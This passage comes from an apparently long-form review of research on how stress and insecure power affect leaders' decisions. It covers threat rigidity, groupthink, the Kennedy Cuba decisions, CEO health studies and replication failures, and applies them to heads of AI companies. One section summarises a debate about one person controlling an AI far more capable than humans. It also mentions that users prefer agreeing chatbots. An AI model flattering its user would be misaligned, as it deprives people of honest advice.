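The stressed men trusted more often than the others (d = 0.62), betrayed their partners less often (d = 0.60) and shared more (d = 0.57). They were no more willing to gamble on a die, so a general taste for risk doesn't explain the extra trust. The results fit the "tend and befriend" hypothesis, which holds that people under threat look for allies. Shelley Taylor and colleagues proposed it in 2000, mainly to describe women.

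*The Effects of Social Context and Acute Stress on Decision-making Under Uncertainty* (FeldmanHall, Raio and colleagues, 2015) used ice water rather than an interview to stress half of its 56 participants. Each participant could send up to $10 to each of 36 partners, whose replies actually came from a computer. Stressed people sent $3.27 on average, compared with $3.81 for the others. In a lottery with the same payoffs, stressed people bet more ($4.31 compared with $3.74). The difference in stress's effect between the two games was statistically significant (p = 0.016), but the trust game alone is weak evidence that stress reduces trust. Its reported averages and standard deviations imply an effect size (d) of about 0.27, which could easily be chance with 28 people in each group.

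FeldmanHall and colleagues suggested that being judged makes people want to repair their social ties, while stress from cold water does not. Later experiments don't fit this well. In *Acute social and physical stress interact to influence social behavior*, social evaluation and cold water each tended to lower trust and sharing when used alone, but trust and sharing were at normal levels when the two were combined. *To trust, or not to trust?* also compared stressors with and without an audience. Stress was associated with less trust overall, although people whose bodies reacted more strongly trusted more.

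The best summary is a meta-analysis of 23 studies with 2,197 participants, *Does stress make us more—or less—prosocial?* (Nitschke, Forbes and Lamm, 2022). It found that stress had almost no average effect on trust, sharing and similar behaviour (−0.06 standard deviations), and that the type of stressor made no difference. *The Effects of psychosocial stress on Social and Non-social Decision-making* (Kluwe-Schiavon, 2023) reviewed 27 studies that used the mock interview and concluded that stress tends to increase cooperation. But its published summary doesn't give the size of that effect, so the estimate near zero is safer to rely on.

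An average near zero can hide opposite reactions to different people. Oswald, Dvorak and colleagues, in *Tend-and-befriend toward peers, fight-or-flight toward stressors* (2026), had 121 people go through the mock interview and then play the games with other participants and members of the panel that had just judged them. On average, they trusted a fellow participant in 2.5 of 4 rounds and a panel member in 2.0. They also shared less with panel members and punished them more. The study had no unstressed group, and people with stronger stress reactions did not favor fellow participants over the panel any more than others did, so participants might have treated the panel this way even when calm.

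If the pattern comes from stress, a chief executive who has just faced hard questions from her board may trust the directors less than colleagues who asked her none. That would be a bad way to choose advisers, because directors are supposed to ask hard questions.

Most help in a crisis takes effort, unlike giving away a few coins. In *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour*, men could exert physical effort to earn money for themselves or someone else. When little effort was needed, the 46 stressed men favoured their own rewards more than the 45 unstressed men did.

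### When a group feels threatened

The best-known theory of how organisations react to danger comes from Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*. By a threat they mean, as Amabile and Conti (1999) put it in a study of a company cutting jobs, an outside event that people expect to harm their vital interests. The theory describes three changes:

1. The group takes in less information. Its attention narrows and it uses fewer sources.
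2. Control moves upward, and fewer people influence the decision.
3. The group falls back on the response it knows best.

Suppose thieves copy an AI company's model weights. The chief executive stops reading routine reports, settles the response with two deputies, and launches the next model sooner, which has worked against rivals before. No one consults the engineers who know how the thieves got in, and an early launch may leave the same vulnerability unfixed.

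Staw and colleagues expected a threat to unite a group behind its leader only when the group blames an outsider and thinks it can win. If members blame their own organisation or expect to lose, the theory predicts that they will become less united and argue more, and that the leader's influence will weaken. The same theft could therefore make critics less willing to speak up if staff blame foreign spies, but more willing if staff blame the chief executive for neglecting security.

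Staw and colleagues thought rigidity was harmful only in some situations. A practised response is often the right one when conditions have changed only a little. Relying on it is dangerous when conditions have changed so much that past experience no longer applies, which is more likely with a new technology than with a familiar business problem.

Staw and colleagues relied entirely on existing research, and much of their evidence about individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s. A later field study, *Bargaining cycles and work-related attitudes* (Griffin, Tesluk and Jacobs, 1995), fits their theory. It found that unionised teachers held more similar attitudes in years when their school districts were negotiating contracts. But a contract dispute gives everyone the same news to react to, so similar attitudes don't prove that anyone suppressed dissent.

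Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, tested the second step directly and found something different. Each of 78 US Navy students worked with a supposed partner, an actor on videotape who appeared to be either a lieutenant or a low-ranking seaman. The student judged which of two patterns contained more white, saw the partner's answer, and then gave a final answer. Some students expected the experimenters to release tear gas during the task and believed that only their own score would count for the team.

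Under this threat, students paired with the lieutenant gave way in 59% of disagreements, compared with 43% when calm. People who outranked their partner also gave way more often, in about 40% of disagreements compared with 27%. They should have given way less if the threat had shifted control to those of higher rank.

The patterns had no right answer and the partners could not talk, so the experiment differs greatly from an executive arguing with her staff about a launch. Still, it is evidence against the idea that leaders under stress automatically stop listening. The greater danger may be that subordinates defer more, which would leave even a receptive leader without honest advice. Driskell and Salas cite a flight-simulator study in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during landing. A quarter of the flights crashed because the first officer did not take over.

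Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) likewise argue that organisations under threat don't inevitably become rigid. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) found that many researchers who cite threat-rigidity theory ignore its core arguments, and that after more than four decades of research it is still unclear which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions. The theory is useful for identifying what to watch for in a crisis, but it can't reliably predict how a group will respond.

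### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis offered another explanation of why groups stop arguing. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he described groups whose members want unanimity so much that they no longer examine the alternatives properly. His main examples of failure were American foreign-policy decisions, including the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 and the escalation of the Vietnam War.

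Janis thought the main condition for groupthink was a close-knit group. He thought the risk rose if the group was cut off from outsiders, its members had similar backgrounds, the leader announced a preference early, or nobody followed a regular method for comparing options. Stress raised the risk further, especially when an outside threat left members with little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's.

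Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members think the group can't fail and never doubt that it is morally right. They explain away warnings and regard the enemy as too evil or stupid to take seriously. People with doubts keep quiet, so everyone assumes that everyone else agrees. Members press anyone who objects to be loyal. Some become what he called "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the leader.

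Experiments have given groupthink theory little support, although its symptoms are easy to recognise in accounts of failed decisions. In *A Laboratory Test of Some Implications of Janis's Groupthink Hypothesis* (1977), Matie Flowers varied both how close-knit teams were and how their leaders behaved. Teams whose leaders invited discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. How close-knit the teams were made no difference. In *Beyond Fiasco* (1993), Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller reviewed the research and concluded that most of the support for the theory came from retrospective studies of famous failures.

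Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) reached a similar result with historical material in *Assessing Political Group Dynamics*. Raters used a standard set of statements to describe how well-known governments and advisory groups had worked. Poor procedures and structure were associated with symptoms of groupthink, but neither closeness nor outside threat predicted those symptoms. Staw and colleagues had pointed out that every failure Janis used as an example involved an outside threat, so threat might matter more than closeness. But the successes he used, including the Cuban missile crisis, also involved threats.

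The evidence therefore supports one part of the theory better than the whole. A leader who states her preference first and runs a closed discussion probably hears fewer alternatives, as the studies of power and talking time also suggested. There is no good evidence that hiring executives who dislike each other would protect a company.

### Integrative complexity

Researchers can't put a president through a mock interview, but they can score what he wrote. Integrative complexity measures how many viewpoints a text recognises and how far it connects them, whatever position it takes. Trained scorers rate each passage from 1 to 7. The following sentences about an AI launch illustrate the main steps:

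| Score | What the passage does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises one viewpoint | "We must launch now, because delay only helps our rivals." |
| 3 | Recognises several without connecting them | "A launch now would win users. More testing might find a serious flaw." |
| 5 | Connects them | "A small trial would test the model on real users while limiting the harm from a flaw, so we can trade speed against safety." |
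| 7 | Explains the connections through a broader principle | "How widely we release each model should depend on how quickly we could detect and reverse a mistake. That rule covers both rivalry and safety." |

In *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises* (1977), Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock scored the complexity of diplomatic messages from five crises. The crises of 1914 and 1950 ended in war, and those of 1911, 1948 and 1962 did not. Leaders' messages were less complex in the crises that led to war. As the climax approached, complexity fell in 1914 and rose in 1962.

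In June 1914, a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. On 23 July, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to answer an ultimatum, and by early August most of Europe's great powers were at war. In *The 1914 Case* (1965), the political scientist Ole Holsti found that, as tension grew, leaders increasingly wrote as if their own side had few choices and the enemy had many. Stress could have narrowed their thinking in this way, but their choices really were shrinking, because a country that delayed calling up its army risked being attacked before it was ready.

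The complexity scores have a similar problem, because they may not reflect the thinking that led to a decision. A government that has decided to fight has no reason to write a balanced letter to its enemy, so its messages may be simple because it has already decided. A leader may also use simple language to appear determined, or leave the drafting to officials.

Complex reasoning also isn't always better. In *Churchill's Cognitive and Rhetorical Style* (1996), Tetlock and Anthony Tyler examined Winston Churchill's arguments about Nazi Germany and self-government for India. In both debates he reasoned less complexly than his main opponents. Most people now think he was right about Germany and wrong about India. So if a chief executive's memos become less complex during a crisis, that might be worth noticing, but it wouldn't show that her decision was wrong.

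### Kennedy's two decisions about Cuba

The Bay of Pigs invasion and the Cuban missile crisis are attractive to compare because President John F. Kennedy made the decisions in both, within 18 months and with many of the same advisers. In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) landed in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. His forces defeated them in three days. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House adviser, had opposed the plan in private memos but said little in the meetings, and later blamed himself for not speaking up. After the president made up his mind, his brother Robert had told Schlesinger to keep his doubts to himself.

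In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. John F. Kennedy now organised the advice differently:

- He brought in people from outside the usual circle, including former officials.
- He stayed away from some meetings so that advisers would speak more freely.
- Advisers argued with little regard to rank, and Robert Kennedy and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen pressed them on weak points.
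- Separate groups wrote up the case for a naval blockade and the case for an air strike, then criticised each other's papers.

Kennedy had leaned towards an air strike on the first day. He kept the discovery secret for six days while the advisers argued, then announced a blockade. Six days later, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

Janis saw the first decision as groupthink and the second as an example of how to prevent it. The comparison shows that severe danger need not end disagreement, since debate was more open in the more frightening case. But later evidence has complicated both of his interpretations.

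Declassified records suggest that the Bay of Pigs invasion went wrong partly because the CIA did not share what it knew with President Kennedy. In November 1960, CIA planners had concluded that a landing of this kind could not succeed without the American military. Historians have found no sign that the agency told Kennedy this. Notes by its director, Allen Dulles, suggest that he expected Kennedy to send in American forces if the invasion was about to fail, although Kennedy had ruled that out. Roderick Kramer argued in *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later* (1998) that political calculation explains Kennedy's choice better than groupthink does, since cancelling a plan he had inherited from President Eisenhower would have made him look weak. More open meetings might have exposed the CIA's assumptions, but only if someone who knew about them had spoken up.

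Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days*, for years the best-known inside account of the Cuban missile crisis, presents him as a voice for restraint. But President Kennedy had secretly recorded many of the meetings, and the historian Sheldon Stern compared the tapes with the memoir in *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory* (2012). On the tapes, Robert Kennedy often argued for tougher action.

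The tapes also show that Kennedy was more willing to compromise than most of his advisers. On 27 October, Khrushchev demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Most advisers opposed such a trade. That evening, Kennedy met a smaller group and then had his brother promise the Soviet ambassador privately that the missiles would go. The other advisers did not know about the promise, and the public did not learn of it for years.

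Historians disagree about how much the committee's debates contributed to the outcome, compared with Kennedy's own caution and Khrushchev's willingness to retreat. If Kennedy's caution was decisive, the case does not support relying on advisers to restrain a powerful leader, because Kennedy was the one restraining them. Luck also mattered. The advisers did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an American invasion.

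### What a few famous crises can show

Janis chose his cases by their outcomes, so it is hard to tell whether the features he found caused the failures. Suppose 80% of governments in a crisis rely on a close-knit group. Then about 80% of disasters will involve one even if closeness does no harm. Only a comparison with ordinary successes and forgotten near misses could show whether close-knit groups fail more often. Knowing the outcome also affects how participants and historians tell the story, because they look for bad meetings behind a disaster and good ones behind a success.

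Suedfeld and Tetlock compared crises that ended in war with crises that ended peacefully, but they had only five in total. Even if the two that ended in war had the two lowest scores, this would happen by chance one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick two crises out of five. Scoring hundreds of messages makes each crisis's average more precise, but the sample is still five crises.

*Decision Making during International Crises* (1987), by Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth, found that better decision procedures were associated with better outcomes in 19 crises American leaders faced after the Second World War. The researchers rated the procedures by looking for failures such as ignoring alternatives or neglecting risks, and outside experts rated the outcomes. The correlations were about 0.6. But the procedure ratings relied on histories written by people who already knew what had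 happened, and easier crises may have allowed both better discussion and better results.

These cases are good evidence that an adviser can keep quiet about a plan he thinks is wrong, and that a president can hear real disagreement during a nuclear crisis. They can't show how often either happens, or how much Kennedy's changes would help the head of an AI company. That would require records of many crises, including unremarkable ones, with the quality of the discussion rated before anyone knew the result.

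## When power is insecure

Stress probably affects powerful people differently from everyone else. Power can protect people from stress while they feel sure of keeping it, but can add to their stress once they might lose it. So we probably can't predict how a powerful person will behave in a crisis by adding the average effect of power to the average effect of stress.

### Leaders with secure jobs

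The belief that being in charge is stressful comes partly from a 1958 experiment in which monkeys that could control electric shocks developed more ulcers than monkeys that received shocks they could not control. But the experimenters had given control to the more emotionally reactive monkeys rather than assigning it at random, and those monkeys may have been more prone to ulcers anyway.

*Leadership is associated with lower levels of stress* (Sherman, Lee and colleagues, 2012) found the opposite in people. The researchers measured cortisol in the saliva of about 200 adults, many of them American officials and military officers attending a course at Harvard. Those who managed others had cortisol levels 0.54 standard deviations lower than those who didn't, and reported less anxiety, although they slept about 40 minutes less. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age,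 sex, education, income and mood.

In a second study, of leaders only, higher-ranking leaders had lower cortisol and less anxiety than lower-ranking ones. Sherman and colleagues attribute this to a sense of control, which they measured with Anderson's sense-of-power questionnaire. Sense of control accounted for the whole link between rank and anxiety. It explained cortisol less well, because its relationship with cortisol was not quite significant (p = 0.09). Leaders with more total subordinates and more authority over them felt more in control, but the number of people they managed directly was not associated with sense of control.

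As with the monkeys, selection could explain part of the result, because calm people may be more likely to become leaders. The leaders also had unusually safe jobs. Their employers were investing in their careers, and an organisation in turmoil would be unlikely to send anyone on such a course. Sherman and his co-author Jennifer Lerner told the Harvard Gazette that leaders in "contested hierarchies" probably have more stress. Cortisol measured on a single afternoon is also a poor guide to how a leader's body would react to a crisis.

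High rank doesn't always bring low stress. *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men* reports no link between status and stress in an egalitarian society. It also notes that high-ranking marmosets are more stressed than lower-ranking ones, apparently because keeping their rank takes effort.

### When a leader could be demoted

Robert Sapolsky's research on baboons suggested that security affects stress more than rank alone does. Low-ranking males showed more signs of stress when the hierarchy was stable, but high-ranking males showed more when it was unstable.

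Erik Knight and Pranjal Mehta tested the same idea on 118 students in *Hierarchy stability moderates the impact of status on stress and performance in humans* (2017). They randomly assigned the students to be managers or builders in a puzzle task, much like Galinsky's Lego experiment. Before the task, everyone did the mock job interview. The researchers told some students that their performance in the interview could change their role, and told others that the roles were fixed.

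Managers who could lose their role had a much larger rise in cortisol than managers who could not (d ≈ 0.8), and their levels were still raised 40 minutes after the interview. Among builders, it made no difference whether the roles could change. Managers felt more in control than builders only when their role was safe.

Independent observers who watched videos of the interviews rated secure managers well above builders with no chance of promotion. When the roles could change, managers and builders performed equally well, mostly because builders did better when they had a chance to move up. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that insecurity harms the performance of people in charge, though it is good evidence that insecurity stresses them.

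*Unstable power threatens the powerful and challenges the powerless* (Scheepers, Röell and Ellemers, 2015) reports a similar pattern in heart and blood-vessel measurements. The researchers assigned students to be either the "chief designer" of a house or an assistant, and told some that the roles might change halfway through. While recording a speech, chief designers who might lose the role tended towards a response that psychologists associate with threat, in which the blood vessels tighten but the heart pumps no more blood. Assistants who might gain the role tended towards a healthier response, in which the vessels relax and the heart pumps more. The groups were small, especially since blood-pressure data were missing or incomplete for 15 of the 80 students.

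### Risk-taking when power is insecure

*Something to lose and nothing to gain* (Jordan, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2011) tested whether this kind of stress changes how much risk people take. The four studies varied how much power people had and how stable it was, then had them choose between sure and uncertain outcomes, make a business decision, play blackjack or inflate virtual balloons. The table shows the results alongside Knight and Mehta's.

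| Position | Risk-taking (Jordan and colleagues) | Rise in cortisol (Knight and Mehta) |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful and secure | Less | Smaller |
| Powerful but could lose it | More | Larger |
| Powerless with no prospect of change | More | Similar to the other powerless group |
| Powerless but could rise | Less | Similar to the other powerless group |

This pattern shows why adding the two effects can fail. Suppose that the two bolder groups gamble 60% of the time and the two more cautious groups 40%. Powerful people then gamble 50% of the time on average, and so do powerless people, so a study that ignored security would find no effect of power. People in unstable positions also average 50%, so a study that ignored power would find no effect of instability. If we add these two zero effects, we predict that a powerful person who could lose her position will gamble 50% of the time, but she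 gambles 60% of the time.

Jordan and colleagues attribute the pattern to stress because the two bolder groups showed more bodily arousal, inducing stress made people take more risks, and the effect of power and stability depended on how well people tolerated stress. The second result fits poorly with the experiments by Sokol-Hessner's and Parslow's teams, in which acute stress did not change attitudes to risk. *Rank, Stress, and Risk* (2024) proposes instead that people who lose rank take risks to regain it, and that taking those risks stresses them. That is only a conjecture, and both explanations could be partly right.

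Maner's experiments suggest the opposite about risk. As Scheepers and colleagues summarise them, power made people bolder only when it was stable, and powerful people in unstable positions became more cautious. Perhaps insecure leaders take risks that might save their position and avoid risks that might lose it, but none of these experiments tested that. A chief executive who fears her board will replace her might rush out a model to win the directors over, or delay it because a failed launch would get her fired.

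The studies agree more about stress than about risk. Three research teams, using different bodily measures, found that people in power show stronger stress reactions when they could lose their position. The studies disagree about powerless people with no prospect of change. Jordan and colleagues found that these people were stressed, while Scheepers and colleagues found that they disengaged from the task.

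### Distrust and mistreatment of staff

Fear of losing power may also make leaders trust the people around them less. *Leader power, power stability, and interpersonal trust* (Mooijman, van Dijk and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments and a field study in which people with unstable power trusted others less because they worried about losing it. This could help explain the mixed results of earlier studies of power and trust, most of which did not vary how secure the power was.

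Rice Business' *When Power Feels Precarious, Trust Falls Apart* describes one of the experiments, in which researchers asked 206 people to imagine being a vice-president of sales and told some that the company would move them to another division. Those people trusted their co-workers less, whether or not they were given a reason for the move. The distrust appeared even when losing power came with an economic benefit. But people about to leave have less reason to rely on their current colleagues, so part of the effect may come from the move rather than the loss of power. In the field study, which avoids this problem, managers with relatively high power who saw their jobs as unstable expressed more distrust of their subordinates, though distrustful managers may simply see more threats to their jobs.

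Losing some power can also reduce trust. IESE, a Spanish business school, describes a nine-month study of teams in which members who felt they had lost power, for instance because a colleague was promoted, came to trust their teammates less.

Leaders who fear losing power also tend to treat people worse. In *Fear of losing power corrupts those who wield it*, Wisse, Rus and colleagues (2019) surveyed leaders and their subordinates in two field studies and ran an experiment with an imaginary scenario. Leaders who were more afraid of losing power behaved more selfishly, and the link was stronger in organisations where people competed. Wisse and colleagues suggest that such leaders want to enjoy the benefits of power while they still can. *Fear is the path to the dark side* reports a similar link between fear of losing power and abuse of subordinates, based on an experiment with 365 leaders and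 a field study of 546 leaders and 1,718 subordinates.

Surveys like these can't show whether the fear or the mistreatment came first, because a leader who exploits or bullies people has good reason to fear that they will try to remove her. The scenario experiments support the idea that fear comes first, but they measured what people said they would do in an imagined job.

### What pressure does to chief executives' health

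Researchers can't randomly threaten chief executives with the loss of their jobs, so *CEO Stress, Aging, and Death* (Borgschulte, Guenzel and colleagues, 2025) uses two natural experiments, in which outside events put some executives under more pressure than others. Chief executives are useful subjects because they are rich. When ordinary workers fall ill after losing a job, poverty could be the cause, but that is unlikely for the head of a large company.

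The first natural experiment was a severe industry downturn, which the researchers defined as a 30% fall over two years in the share price of the typical company in the industry. They traced the births and deaths of 1,900 chief executives of large American companies. At any given age, those who had been through a downturn died at a 15% higher rate than those who had not, as if they were 1.1 years older. For comparison, smoking until age 30 shortens life by about a year.

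The researchers also ran 3,002 photographs of chief executives through software that estimates how old a face looks. They compared how much executives' faces aged from before the 2007–2008 financial crisis to after it in distressed and undamaged industries. The estimated effect of the downturn was about one additional year of apparent aging for executives in distressed industries.

The second natural experiment studied a reduction in pressure. In a hostile takeover, a buyer gains control of a company against the wishes of its managers, who often lose their jobs. In the mid-1980s, American states began passing laws that made such takeovers harder. Because states passed these laws at different times, the researchers could compare executives who had this protection with those who did not yet have it. They included only chief executives appointed before the laws, since the laws might have attracted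 a different kind of person to the job. Each year of protection lowered the death rate by about 4%, and the average protected executive gained about two years of life.

Some economists doubt that the laws prevented many takeovers, but executives may have felt safer anyway. Borgschulte and colleagues inferred stress from the executives' circumstances and did not measure cortisol or any other sign of it. Downturns also bring longer hours and painful tasks such as layoffs, so the takeover laws are the better test of insecurity itself.

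The researchers studied executives' faces and deaths, not their decisions, so neither result shows that pressure made those decisions worse. A person can age faster under strain and still judge well. Other research they cite shows that protected executives bargained less hard over wages and opened and closed fewer plants. Their companies obtained fewer and less valuable patents, and some executives destroyed value to make financial trouble less likely. Like the secure and powerful people in Jordan's studies, these executives seem to have avoided risk. An AI executive with similar protection might be less tempted by a reckless launch but also slower to cancel a failing project or overrule a popular team.

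### Would completely secure power improve people?

If the fear of losing power makes leaders selfish and distrustful, leaders who could never lose it might behave well. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, defended that view in an online debate in 2026. He considered a future in which one person controls an AI far more capable than any human.

Herd argues that no ruler in history has had truly secure power. Kings could lose their thrones and then their lives, so they had reasons to be cruel, and their advisers had reasons to flatter them. Many of the deaths under dictators came from ignorance rather than malice. In the Soviet Union, for instance, a regional party chief promised Nikita Khrushchev to triple meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that output later collapsed. An honest and highly capable AI would prevent such mistakes. It would also let rulers be generous while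 giving up almost nothing, so a ruler who cared even slightly about other people would make them rich. Herd expects that most people would become better over decades or centuries of safety and honest criticism.

He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%, while stressing how uncertain he is. He accepts that a sadistic ruler would be a catastrophe. He would prefer that nobody built an AI that could take over the world, but he claims that one ruler would be less dangerous than giving everyone such an AI.

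His opponent in the debate thought that a small elite in control of such an AI would probably mistreat everyone else. Other participants questioned whether safety makes people better. One argued that people usually improve because something has gone wrong in their lives, so a ruler who could have any pleasure on request would have little reason to seek out criticism. The same critic added that the AI's own outlook would shape the ruler's beliefs. Another pointed out that many physically safe people still worry about what others think of them, so a ruler might try to control culture to stay admired. Herd replied that such worries are far milder than the fear of torture, and that the easiest way to win admiration would be to treat people well.

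The research best supports the first step of Herd's argument. Mooijman's and Wisse's studies both link the fear of losing power to worse treatment of others, and Wisse's found a stronger link where people compete. Both compare frightened leaders with calmer ones, so they show that fear can make leaders worse, but not that security makes them better than they were before they had power.

Some effects of power occur without fear. In See's experiments, people who recalled having power took less advice even though nobody was threatening to take anything from them. A ruler whom nobody could challenge might therefore listen less.

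An honest AI adviser would help only if the ruler wanted honesty. People give more weight to advisers who seem skilled, and an AI with a long record of being right would seem very skilled. But Rathje's participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them and tended to think those chatbots were unbiased. Herd expects that a ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember asking. But a ruler who kept choosing the more pleasant of two advisers might never notice that this amounted to asking for flattery.

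Executives protected by the takeover laws became less active. This is the closest real evidence on complacency, and it fits the critics' prediction better than Herd's, though running a company less actively is not a moral failing. The mock job interview supports the point about social anxiety, since it raises cortisol in most people even though the panel can do nothing worse than think badly of them, but it doesn't show that such anxiety would make a ruler cruel.

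None of these studies observed unlimited or permanent power. For Knight and Mehta's students, secure power meant keeping a role until the end of a puzzle. For Sherman's officers, it meant a settled career under superiors who could still discipline them. Executives protected by takeover laws still answered to boards, courts and customers. Herd's ruler would neither fear being overthrown nor have to answer to anyone. Keltner and colleagues expected accountability to restrain powerful people, so removing it could undo whatever good the security did. Herd says history is a poor guide because nobody has ever held such power, but for the same reason, no study can support his estimate of 90–99%.

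## How far the findings apply to founders and chief executives

Any claim about the head of an AI company rests on studies of other people. An effect found in students might not be real. Even a real effect might fade after an hour, not occur in experienced leaders, or be due to the kind of person who seeks power rather than to power itself.

### Effects that shrink in larger studies

Pascal Burgmer and Birte Englich reported in 2012 that people who felt powerful were better at golf and darts. They holed an average of 3.28 putts, compared with 2.28 for the others. The effect was large in both sports (d = 0.71 and 0.73), but only 82 people took part. In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015) ran the golf experiment twice and also had people trace shapes with a mirror-reversed cursor. Across 603 people, the effect was 0.09, with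 a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.22. FORRT's *Bullseye!*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no later attempt.

A replication can fail even if the original finding is true, because the participants may never have felt powerful. Researchers test for this with a manipulation check, which measures whether the exercise produced the intended state. Cusack and colleagues used two checks. Raters who didn't know the purpose of the study saw far more power in the essays of people asked to recall having it (d = 3.7). But when the participants rated how much in charge they had felt, the groups differed by only 0.4, and in two experiments the difference was not significant.

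This could mean the original claim is still correct, but other results make that unlikely. In one tracing experiment, the power group felt more in charge (d = 0.56) but traced no better (d = 0.01). Cusack and colleagues also compared only the golfers whose ratings matched their group. Those in the power group holed 0.4 more putts on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The timing of the question probably weakened the check. Researchers who asked right after the writing exercise found an average difference of 2.5, while Cusack's team, like Burgmer and Englich, asked only after the task. If the feeling of power fades that quickly, the exercise is a poor imitation of a job in which a leader is reminded of her power every day.

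Research on how power affects people's ability to see things from another person's position has replicated no better. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated an experiment in which a diner sends a sarcastic email praising a bad restaurant. Participants know that the praise is sarcastic and judge whether the recipient will realise it. The experiment comes from the same paper as the one in which students drew an E on their foreheads, which *Many Labs 3* did not repeat. In the original study of 42 students, those who had recalled having power were more likely to assume that the recipient would understand (d = 0.77). In the replication, with 2,969 participants, the effect was 0.03.

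Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) repeated the E task and reported the results in a conference poster, *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*. Only their online American sample leaned in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, where 1 means no difference, and the plausible range of 0.55 to 1.33 is wide enough to include a moderate effect.

Some exercises make people feel powerful without changing what they do. SPSP describes a study in which Eva Ranehill and colleagues tried to replicate research on "power posing", which means standing or sitting in an expansive posture. People who held the poses felt more powerful but did not take more risks. Khademi and colleagues found much the same using a writing exercise and lottery tickets. FORRT's *Power Posing* lists three replications; two failed and one had mixed results.

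#### Publication bias

Journals prefer significant results, so the published studies can suggest an effect that doesn't exist. One test for this, the p-curve, uses the distribution of the significant p-values. If an effect is real, many of them should be very small, such as 0.001. If there is no effect, they should spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. Joseph Simmons and Uri Simonsohn applied the test to 33 studies of power posing in *Power Posing: P-Curving the Evidence* (2017) and found a pattern that fits an average effect of zero. Amy Cuddy, who made the poses famous, replied with colleagues in 2018 that a larger set of studies showed real effects, most clearly on feelings of power.

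The p-curve is more encouraging for power research in general. In a set of 293 published experiments, those comparing powerful people with powerless people showed signs of a real effect, with or without a neutral group. Those comparing powerful people only with a neutral group did not (p = 0.20). This last comparison matters most for a chief executive, who has moved to great power from ordinary influence rather than from powerlessness.

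Schaerer and colleagues found that in 52.5% of studies comparing only powerful and powerless people, researchers attributed the difference to high power, although this design cannot show which group had changed. In their own experiments, people with little power were as likely as powerful people to treat others as tools for reaching a goal. Being in an unequal relationship may cause that behaviour, whether a person has more power or less.

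Defenders of the writing exercise argue that it works only when people can easily recall a time they had power, because those who struggle to recall one may end up feeling powerless. This is plausible, but it assumes that how easily people remember something changes what they conclude from it, and the evidence for that effect is also in doubt. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias can fully explain 200 significant results in that literature, and that the only preregistered replication also fails to support the effect.

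Another dispute concerns the difference between power over others and freedom from their influence. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* tested 295 people, compared with 113 in the original experiment. Neither kind of power made people more inclined to act. Power over others led to less stereotyping than freedom from influence did, as in the original, but the effects were much smaller. In *Social and Personal Power*, the original researchers reply that the results largely support them, partly because both kinds of power again had similar effects on the inclination to act. But the results would also be similar if the exercises meant to make people feel powerful did nothing. Their better argument is that the replicators changed the instructions and used an unreliable measure of stereotyping.

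These failures don't discredit every finding. Several teams, including See and colleagues, found that power reduces advice taking, though mostly in small samples. But an effect found only after a short writing exercise, in fewer than a hundred students, is weak evidence about people in general and weaker evidence about chief executives.

### Ten minutes of power and ten years of it

Giving people control over money best answers the complaint that recalling power isn't the same as having it. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues did this in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). Leaders decided how much they and their followers would earn. They could choose an option that benefited the whole group, or one that increased their own earnings but reduced the group's total. The researchers varied how many followers leaders had and how many options they could choose from.

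In the first study, with 478 people, leaders took more for themselves when they had more followers or more options. The second study, with 240 people, followed leaders' choices over time. Those who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but power still affected them as the game went on. Powerful leaders with high testosterone made selfish choices most often.

This is stronger evidence than any written account of a remembered promotion, because the experimenters assigned power at random and the choices cost other people money. But leaders with more options also had more ways to take money, so the results may reflect greater opportunity rather than a change in how leaders think. Either effect would matter in a company. The game also had no board or newspapers, and it measured selfishness, not risk-taking or openness to dissent.

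For the diary study *Power in Everyday Life* (2016), Pamela Smith and Wilhelm Hofmann contacted about 200 adults several times a day during their normal lives and asked about their situation, mood and thoughts. People's sense of power depended more on their role at the time than on lasting differences between them. Some predictions from laboratory experiments held up and others needed qualifying, partly because people in powerful positions also felt responsible. Low power had stronger effects than high power, which is another reason to suspect that experiments comparing the two overstate the effects of power on people at the top.

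Trevor Foulk and colleagues studied about a hundred managers in *Heavy Is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2018). On days when managers felt more powerful, they reported treating colleagues more abusively and perceiving more rudeness from them. The researchers compared each manager's answers across days, so lasting differences in character can't explain the pattern. However, the managers described their own conduct, and a bad mood could affect all of a manager's answers that day.

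None of these studies shows how a decade in charge affects a leader. The effects could fade as people get used to power, just as they get used to a higher salary. They could also accumulate, because people who disagree with a founder leave her surrounded by those who flatter her. Both are guesses, and a study lasting days cannot show which is right.

### Do experienced leaders reason differently?

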